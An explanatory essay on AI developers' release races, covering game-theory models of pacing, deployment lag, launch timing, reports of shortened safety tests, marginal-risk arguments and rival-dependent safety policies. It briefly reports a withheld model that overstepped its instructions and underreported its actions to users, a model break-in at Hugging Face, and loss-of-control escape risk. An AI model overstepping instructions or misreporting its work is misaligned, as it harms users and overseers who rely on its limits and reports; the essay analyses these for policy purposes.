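The table describes strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Firms can also respond to past behaviour, as in the threat to race after any lapse. Permanent pacing is still impossible below 4 per cent, but the proof in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms must race all the time also requires *r* + *h* to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 85 per cent a year in the example. Few companies discount the future that steeply, and at more ordinary rates the theorem does not rule out partial slowdowns.

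Whether firms that can pace will do so also depends on where they start. If capability is already far above the threshold, they would have to go a long time without growth, and with the danger still present, while safety catches up. At a hazard of 6 per cent and a discount rate of 20 per cent, two equally matched firms would pause if safety needed up to about 15 months to catch up, and keep racing if it needed longer. An agreement to pace may therefore have to come before capability gets too far above the threshold.

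The most profitable arrangement for the firms may not be the safest. When *r* + *h* is below α and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, firms can earn more by taking turns to race while the other waits than by pacing, but this takes them above the threshold. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 4.5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium where the firms start level on the threshold. But the proof requires *g* above one half and *r* above α, and the example's discount rate of 20 per cent is too low to meet these conditions.

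### How a late release hides a lead

Developers have models that outsiders can't yet see or use, but so far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. The *deployment lag* is the time between having a capability internally and deploying it. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag before it earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival.

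With a lag, a firm can cheat for a while without anyone noticing. If the lag is six months and *g* is 0.6, a firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead worth about ten weeks of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch a firm that is also at full speed. A longer lag means a bigger lead and a stronger temptation. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 20 per cent, the paper's formula gives these limits:

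| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | None |
| 4.5% a year | 7 months |
| 5% a year | 15 months |
| 6% a year | 33 months |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

In this version of the model, racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk, so even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing.

Staged and restricted releases can make restraint in development harder to trust, because they lengthen the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose two developers normally take three months to release a finished model, and both add six months of safety testing, bringing the lag to nine months. At a hazard of 4.5 per cent, they could sustain pacing with the shorter lag but not the longer one, since each has to worry about what the other is building in the meantime. At 5 per cent, pacing would survive the change. The extra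 testing may still be worth having.

A developer can avoid this by reporting what it has internally. Its rivals then see its progress at once, while the public still gets the model only after testing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators placed inside the companies could do the reporting. Developers already disclose some things themselves. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Rivals learned something about what Anthropic had, but Anthropic chose what to disclose, and one striking result is weak evidence of how fast its models are improving.

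More information could also make matters worse, as it did in Armstrong and colleagues' race. The teams in that race chose their level of safety once and could not react afterwards, whereas here a firm holds back because it expects its rival to find out and respond. Developers who think the next model will decide everything are closer to the teams in that race, since a rival's response would come too late to deter them.

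Fudenberg and Koh reached a gloomier result in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. So it helps if firms can easily reverse a pause.

### Slower training and later release

Holding back a finished model "isn't pacing", according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and also paced development by postponing pre-training (the long first stage of training) of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted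 the training delay, that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the delay in training is restraint, while the later releases give rivals less information. Rivals can easily see that a model is late, but it's much harder for them to see whether Anthropic's computers are training something else. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which is not the same as matching the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough, and Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that only a law can make every developer comply. A six-week delay at one company is evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down without an order, but it is weak evidence that its rivals will follow.

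### More rivals, unknown safety and unequal damage

Restraint gets harder with more than two firms. Suppose a developer in the assurance game needs every rival to wait, and thinks each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. With one rival, that is well above the required two thirds. With four, the chance that all wait is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is just too low. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts the same difficulty between countries if AI development spreads beyond the United States and China, because an agreement would then have to satisfy more governments. Restraint is more likely than this calculation suggests if one small defector doesn't threaten the rest, but less likely if developers copy each other's worst behaviour.

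The firms in the model also know exactly how fast safety is improving. Real developers don't know this, and they may disagree about it. At a hazard of 5 per cent, a firm that believes *g* is 0.6 has a cutoff of 4 per cent and wants to pace, while a firm that believes *g* is 0.3 has a cutoff of 7 per cent and wants to race. Neither is reckless by its own estimate. Governments have a similar problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies rules that a regulator has to choose before it knows how productive safety research will be.

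It's also doubtful that *g* is fixed. UA.News reports that during its delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. If such transfers speed up safety work, they lower the level of risk at which pacing is worthwhile.

The assumption about disaster seems the least realistic for ordinary releases. In the model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, but both companies would probably survive most misuse. If each incident took away only a tenth of both firms' future profits, incidents would have to happen about once every two and a half years, instead of once every 25, to give the firms the same reason to pace. A series of cyberattacks that developers can survive may therefore never be enough to make them hold back, however bad it is for hospitals and banks. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing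 would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society.

### Whether states behave like firms

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Suppose each country gains power mostly at the other's expense, so that β rises from 0.15 to 0.24 while α stays at 0.25. The two countries then gain almost nothing by racing side by side, and joint pacing is worth more at any hazard above 0.4 per cent a year. But a country whose rival always races still wants to race until the hazard exceeds 10 per cent. Greater rivalry therefore makes joint pacing attractive at much lower risks, but it also widens the range of risks in which the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other.

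A leading country would also have to accept losing its lead, because in the pacing equilibrium the leader slows down and the follower catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader moved at 60% of full speed and the rival at full speed, that lead would disappear in 10 to 20 months. A company might accept this if it made its profits safer, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security probably wouldn't.

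Monitoring is also harder between states. In the two-country game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), monitoring deters each country from secretly advancing to gain a later benefit. The game includes the resources that monitoring takes, but not the security risk of letting a rival see what a country has. For a military power, that risk could be the main objection to monitoring.

States can't easily make up for poor monitoring with penalties. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change their relative payoffs when survival is at stake. They are still optimistic, because they think superintelligence is dangerous enough to make cooperation the better choice for each state, provided it trusts the other. War would destroy most of that trust. According to *The Closing Window*, a long conflict would give each side another reason to develop AI faster, and could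 rule out coordination altogether, even if leaders on both sides came to see AI as a threat to their existence.

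## How to tell a release race from ordinary competition

In a release race, developers release sooner, or test less, than they would if a rule also held back their rivals. Frequent launches alone don't show that this is happening. A developer may launch more often because its research has sped up, because it has bought more computing power, or because it now sells small improvements it would once have saved for a bigger version. In each case its testing can stay as thorough as before.

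Nobody can observe what developers would have done under a rule that didn't exist. The best available evidence of a race is a planned test that a developer shortened, or a launch date that it moved up because of a rival. An earlier launch matters for safety only if the developer had to stop testing early. If a developer finishes testing on Monday and moves its launch from Friday to Wednesday because a rival has announced something, users get the same model after the same tests. Competition can also delay a launch, as when a developer holds back a finished model to spoil a rival's announcement.

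| What an outsider sees | How it bears on a race | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals launch within days of each other | They may be answering each other | Luck, or a shared habit of launching midweek |
| A model gets less testing than its predecessor | A rival may have set the deadline | Faster automated tests, or a smaller change to the model |
| A launch moves forward after a rival's | Strong evidence, if testing shrank too | The model was ready early |
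| A developer waits while rivals sell | Evidence against a race | A faulty product, or a government's request |

A delay shows how willing a developer is to wait only if the developer chose it. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so that model's slow start shows little about OpenAI's own willingness.

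### A lead that lasts seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, seventeen models had taken the lead since GPT-4. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

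The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often a developer was replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini, for example, and GPT-5 from o3-pro. Going by the scores and dates in Epoch's table, the lead changed six times between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, if the two launches of 5 February count as one change. Only two of the six moved the lead to a different company. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it from OpenAI in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro took it back in December. OpenAI may well have replaced its own models quickly because it feared being overtaken, but we can't confirm that from the index.

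Some of the leads are also very small. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch scores them at 155.55 and 155.85, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. In June, the technology site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch has since revised its scores, as it does when it adds models and tests, and its table now puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.29 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

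Short leads also don't show how long developers tested their models. If three developers take turns, each launching a model every five months after four months of testing, the lead changes about every seven weeks even though none of them has shortened its testing.

### How often launches coincide by luck

Some launches would fall close together even if developers ignored each other completely, so close dates alone do not show that one company reacted to another. This applies to the launches of 5 February and to those of September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, although both cases look like reactions.

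Take four developers that each launch six models a year on random days. Any two of them make 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of launches, and there are six ways to pick two developers from four, so there are 216 pairs of launches by different companies. Two launches fall within two days of each other if they share a date or if one comes a day or two before or after the other. That is five dates out of 365. The expected number of close pairs is therefore

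216 × 5/365 ≈ 3.

Coincidence alone would produce about three close pairs of releases a year and 0.6 same-day pairs, so the chance of at least one same-day pair in a year is a bit less than even.

Real launch dates aren't spread evenly over the week. All four launches in the February and September pairs fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If every developer launched only between Tuesday and Thursday, there would be 156 possible dates a year, and three of them, including the launch's own, would fall within two days of any given launch. The expected number of close pairs would rise to 216 × 3/156, or about four.

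Epoch's table allows a rough comparison. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it contains four close pairs of fairly prominent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI:

- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, on 5 and 7 August 2025
- Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both on 5 February 2026
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 and 19 February 2026
- Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 Beta, on 16 and 17 April 2026

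Chance alone would produce about that many close pairs. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on the same day as Claude Opus 4.1, and counting that pair would bring the total to five. Around seven would start to look suspicious, because chance would produce an average of three close pairs a year, and seven or more in only about 3 per cent of years.

The number of close pairs expected by chance depends heavily on what counts as a launch, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of launches. Counting every small variant therefore turns up many coincidences. If each developer launched two models a month, about 47 pairs a year would be close by chance, or almost one a week.

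The calculation can't rule out that a particular pair of releases was timed deliberately. OpenAI may have chosen 5 February because of Anthropic, or the other way round, and the yearly total would look the same. Even deliberate timing would be evidence about publicity and wouldn't show whether either company had skipped a test.

### Reports of shorter tests and moved dates

Evidence about testing comes mostly from employees and testers who spoke to newspapers anonymously. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition with Google influenced the deadline but doesn't prove it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had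 previously taken months, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

Both sides could be right. If an automated test finds the same faults in a day that people used to find in a month, the developer has saved time without giving up any safety. But some faults only turn up when testers have time to try things nobody planned, and automation helps less with those. Settling the question for a given model would require knowing which tests OpenAI had scheduled and which it dropped.

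GPT-5.2 is the best candidate for a model whose release date moved because of a rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and took the lead on Epoch's index. The Verge then reported that OpenAI, which had declared an internal "code red" over the competition, was bringing GPT-5.2 forward from later in December. OpenAI released it on 11 December, 23 days after Google's model. An OpenAI executive said that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its date. If The Verge's account is correct, competition from Google did make OpenAI launch earlier. This would be a release race in the full sense if OpenAI had planned to spend the lost weeks on safety testing, but it is just as likely that it had planned to spend them polishing the product.

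For 2026, there is more evidence of competitive pressure than of specific cuts to safety work. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that competition between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article based on a Reuters analysis, describes companies racing to build the most capable model, to secure enough computing power for the next one, and to go public first. Anthropic was preparing a listing that could value it at two trillion dollars, while OpenAI needed money for computing power, and each new capability could help justify the next round of funding. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the end of August, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

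All this gives developers a motive to hurry. It also makes testing harder to judge from outside, because a developer can keep its testing time constant and still test too little. A month of testing that was enough for a chatbot may be too short for a model that works on its own for days. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

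### What it cost to hold a model back

In the two-developer game, a developer never waits while its rival sells. In 2026, several did, at least for a while.

OpenAI slowed down before it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes this to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to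 the computing cost of running the models it covered.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that when the staged launch began, most paying customers were due to get the model "in the coming days". Even that wait annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

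It's less clear that OpenAI lost its position because of the delay. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that the company had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described it as trying to regain the initiative. But OpenAI claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If that was true, OpenAI was ahead even after pausing and staging the launch. The planned wait was also only days long, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would behave if safety required waiting half a year.

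GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back altogether, looks like stronger evidence of restraint. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described to CBS News a trade-off between models that give up at the first obstacle and models that persist but may do things the user never authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models, but it overstepped its instructions and fell short in reporting its actions to users.

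A developer with no interest in public safety might have held this model back too, because businesses don't want to buy software that exceeds its instructions and describes its own work badly. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost less by waiting than a company with no comparable product would have. It had other reasons to look careful that week. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while their companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. The safety concern may still have been sincere. But in the two-developer game, a developer takes damage to itself into account even when racing, and these faults would mostly have hurt OpenAI.

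OpenAI's later statements describe a more lasting change than a single delay. On the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, an aspiration for now. In November, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements slow its releases. Companies are biased about their own caution, but this admission could put off customers and investors, which makes it somewhat more credible. Launch dates over the next year should show whether it's true.

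Meta's behaviour, or at least its reputation, changed quickly. In August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had disclosed a delay to one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He used the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to emphasise it. Still, if his account is accurate, Meta held back a model even though there was no joint slowdown. What Meta gave up depends on how long the delay lasted and what its rivals released in the meantime.

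### Whether rivals waited

Leaders of rival companies said they wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Business Standard. Musk had also suggested that developers give competitors early access to new models to check for security risks. This might improve testing, but each developer would also learn when a rival was about to launch.

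NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched in September by ten leading Chinese companies. The article estimates that the major American developers launched 10 to 12 that month and reports no sign of anyone slowing down.

The figures show only that rivals didn't stop releasing models when OpenAI paused. The September count can't distinguish a rival that kept to its existing schedule from one that rushed to use the gap. Showing that rivals sped up would require the same count for earlier months, or evidence that one of them had brought a launch forward. The American total also includes variants and specialised versions, which can add to the count without adding much capability. The nearest thing to a matching delay was Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next flagship model, which came too late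 to be a direct response to OpenAI's pause in August.

### What experts expect from competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

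One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the following five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

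| Risk, with no additional measures | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |

Competitive dynamics was thus level with the most severe risks on average, although the experts thought it less likely than the other two to end in catastrophe. Assuming pragmatic measures, they put the probability of catastrophe about 10 percentage points lower, at 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts may think that competition is easier to control than other dangers, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate also has more room to fall, and their design can't separate the two explanations. They deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code.

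The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 16.6 per cent estimate is 12.0 to 21.6. Experts who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. Only nine panel members worked at a frontier AI company, where people would be most likely to know whether a test had been cut short.

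The question also assumed that racing would happen and asked the experts only how much harm it would do. The definition they used covered states as well as companies, and development as well as release. Their answers are good evidence that informed people consider competition dangerous, which is a reason to look for shortened tests and moved dates. The answers can't show that any developer did either, and the panel finished its work before any of the launches and delays of 2026.

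## The argument that a rival will release anyway

A developer under competitive pressure can defend an early release without mentioning profit. It can argue that the public will get an equally dangerous model whatever it does:

1. A rival will soon release an equivalent model.
2. Withholding ours would therefore prevent little harm.
3. Withholding it would cost us revenue, influence or our lead in safety research.
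4. So we should release ours.

The argument is sometimes right. By August 2019, more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, so OpenAI could delay misuse by withholding the full model only while those groups also kept their copies private. Several developers have since written some version of the argument into their safety policies.

### What counts as an equivalent model

The argument holds only if the rival's model is equally useful to the people who would misuse it, which is a stricter condition than an equal test score. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a rival already sells hosted access to a model that is just as capable but blocks most requests for help with hacking. The rival's model is of little use to attackers, so its existence doesn't make publication harmless. Cost also matters, because a model that runs on a laptop reaches people who could never afford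 to rent eight graphics processors, even if it scores a little lower than one that needs them.

The forecast that a rival will release anyway is most likely to be right for a modest improvement, because several developers are probably working on something similar and open-weight models have tended to follow the best closed ones within months. It is much less likely to be right for a model that is far ahead of all others.

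A developer that releases a model because a rival is close behind may cause that rival to release sooner. Rivals can build on published weights or train on a hosted model's answers, and a launch gives them a reason to hurry, as Google's launch of Gemini 3 Pro apparently did for OpenAI.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

*Marginal risk* is the danger a release adds to what is already possible with the models and tools available. Let *H*(*S*) be the harm we expect in a year when attackers can use the set of tools *S*. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then

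*H*(*S* with *m*) − *H*(*S*).

The answer depends heavily on the baseline, which is the set *S*. In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, 130 with the best open-weight model, and 140 if they also use hosted models, whose filters they sometimes get past. A developer is considering publishing the weights of a new model that is as capable as the best hosted one. Criminals could strip out its safeguards, and would then carry out 155 attacks a year and have no use for any other model.

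| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 100 | 55 |
| Best open-weight model | 130 | 25 |
| Everything attackers can get, including filtered hosted models | 140 | 15 |
| Best hosted model, as if it had no filters | 155 | 0 |

For a decision about publishing today, the right figure is 15, because that is the difference publication would make. The 25 would be right if the filters on hosted models never failed. The zero comes from comparing what the models can do instead of what attackers can get them to do. This mistake is easy to make because public test scores measure capability. The 55 measures the total danger this level of AI creates, which matters more to a government writing rules for the whole industry.

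Small marginal risks can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose six developers release models one after another, and each model adds five attacks a year. Each developer can report a marginal risk of only five attacks a year, because it measures from the level after the previous release, even though the six models together add 30.

Marginal risk also lasts only until a rival publishes an equivalent model. If a rival will certainly do so in four months, and the new model would cause 15 extra attacks a year, withholding it prevents five. If the rival is equally likely to take four months or 16, the expected number prevented rises to 12.5. A developer that plans only for the earlier date therefore underestimates the benefit of waiting by more than half. Some of the benefit may outlast the wait, because defenders can use the time to repair software.

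This argument is much weaker for loss of control, where a model causes harm on its own, than for misuse. A criminal with one excellent hacking model gains little from a second, but each developer whose models might escape its control adds a separate chance of an escape. In Gan's model, where the danger is loss of control, one developer's restraint achieved 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

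### When every developer makes the same forecast

The argument can lead to a bad result even among developers who care about the public as much as about themselves. Suppose A and B have equally capable models. If either developer releases its model, the public suffers a harm of 10, and a second release adds no further harm. A developer that withholds its model loses 2 on the same scale, whatever the other does.

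Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B releasing. Withholding prevents harm only if B withholds too, so its expected value to A is 10(1 − *q*). This exceeds the 2 that A loses by withholding as long as *q* is below 80 per cent. If each developer thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to release, both release, as each predicted. If each puts the probability at 70 per cent, with the same models and the same values, both withhold and there is no harm.

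After both have released, A and B can each truthfully say that their own model added no harm, because the other's would have done the same harm. Each release has a marginal risk of zero given the other, but the two together have a marginal risk of 10.

A pessimistic forecast can still be reasonable. If A has ten rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 11 per cent. A release is also likely if even one rival is committed to publishing everything. In these cases A's restraint would prevent little misuse, unless A can change what its rivals do.

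A rival deciding whether to release a model is making the same calculation as the developer, so it is a mistake for the developer to treat the rival's release as something it can't influence. The developer could at least say publicly that it will wait if the others do, and see how they respond.

### What a developer loses by waiting

The claim that a developer would lose a lot by waiting is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rival is close behind. If a rival will release an equivalent model in three weeks, a developer that waits until then loses about three weeks of its lead. If the lead is very valuable because it would last, then no equivalent model is coming soon, and withholding the model would prevent harm for longer. Both claims can be true if customers seldom switch, because even a short lead then has lasting value. But first-mover advantages may be limited for AI models like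 DeepSeek's early ones, according to *DeepSeek*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the reaction to the Chinese company's success.

A developer can also keep much of its revenue by selling hosted access while it withholds the weights. Hosted access wouldn't suit companies that need to keep confidential data on their own machines, and Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine, points out that they could turn from DeepSeek to the open models of Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

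It is harder to estimate the value of influence and leadership in safety research. A developer with one of the strongest models can study dangers that others can't yet observe, and governments are more likely to listen to it. The developer can get much of this benefit without selling the model widely. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, and UK AISI still tested the model and reported on it. But frontier training is expensive, and a company that never sold its best models would probably struggle to pay for the next one.

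The appeal to influence is problematic because a developer can repeat it at every launch. The public gains from that influence only if the developer at some point uses it to make something safer, which may require a delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a leading company can evidently tolerate a delay at least occasionally.

Even when all the premises are true, they only justify matching the access the rival will offer. If the rival will host its model behind filters, its plans don't justify publishing weights. If attackers will soon get a dangerous model from someone else, the most urgent task is to get a good one to defenders, which a programme for vetted users can do.

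### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A *rival-relative rule* is a safety rule whose requirements depend on what other developers have already released. OpenAI has had one since April 2025. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, covers this in a section headed "Marginal risk".

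OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The last condition prevents developers from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 45. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't respond by lowering its own safeguards, because they would have to stay above OpenAI's. But if a third developer released a model with safeguards at 20, OpenAI could drop to 25, so the least careful developer determines how far the others can lower their safeguards.

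The condition about overall risk could prevent that, depending on the baseline. Weaker safeguards will look fairly harmless if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from a world that already contains the careless rival's model, but not if it measures from the world before that release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

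OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. But the clause may not last in its present form. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

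Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that a developer that stops without a lead may let a less careful one get ahead. But if four developers are within weeks of one another, none of them has a significant lead, and a rule like this would require none of them to stop. The policy doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down by choice, as it did in November when it postponed training its next flagship model.

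In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Read literally, this excludes a model that can do no more than an existing one, however dangerous both are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both companies among twelve developers with such policies, and by then Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0.

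METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes a narrower comparison. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, based this template for developers mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The template calls for measures against the theft of unreleased weights, such as encryption and limits on staff access, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market.

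This exemption makes more sense than most rival-relative rules, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it leaves a gap if "less capable" refers to overall ability. A model could be mediocre at most things but unusually good at designing pathogens, which would give a thief good reason to steal it.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek now sorts its own models by how they compare with everyone else's. On 3 December 2026, the company published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe risks from highly capable general-purpose models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas that the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers in each area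 separately. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report, sets out the tiers as follows:

| Tier | Capability compared with other models | What DeepSeek must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It may offer the service and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the red lines, apply strict safeguards and get explicit approval. For weights, also test without guardrails and consider a staged release |
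| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analyse the red lines. It may not publish weights unless it documents a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes the safety margin as the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. Inc. Russia reports that if an L3 model doesn't have enough margin, DeepSeek can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's functions.

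Because DeepSeek compares models area by area, a model with an ordinary overall ranking can still face the strictest conditions. A model that trails in chemistry but matches the best closed models at hacking is in L3 for cyberattacks. This avoids the gap in METR's exemption, as long as the tests in each area are good enough.

DeepSeek requires separate approvals for offering a model through its website or API and for releasing the weights, so customers may be able to use a model on DeepSeek's servers but not on their own. The company can therefore still earn money from a model whose weights it judges too dangerous to publish, instead of withholding the model completely.

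DeepSeek will also switch off its service's filters when it tests models it may release for download, because the download doesn't include them. This is the right starting point, but users can also undo a model's training to refuse requests, so a realistic test would include a version that testers have retrained to comply.

An AI ethics committee oversees the policy, and models in L2 need the committee's approval. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report, the committee will have at least seven members, possibly including outside experts, and DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

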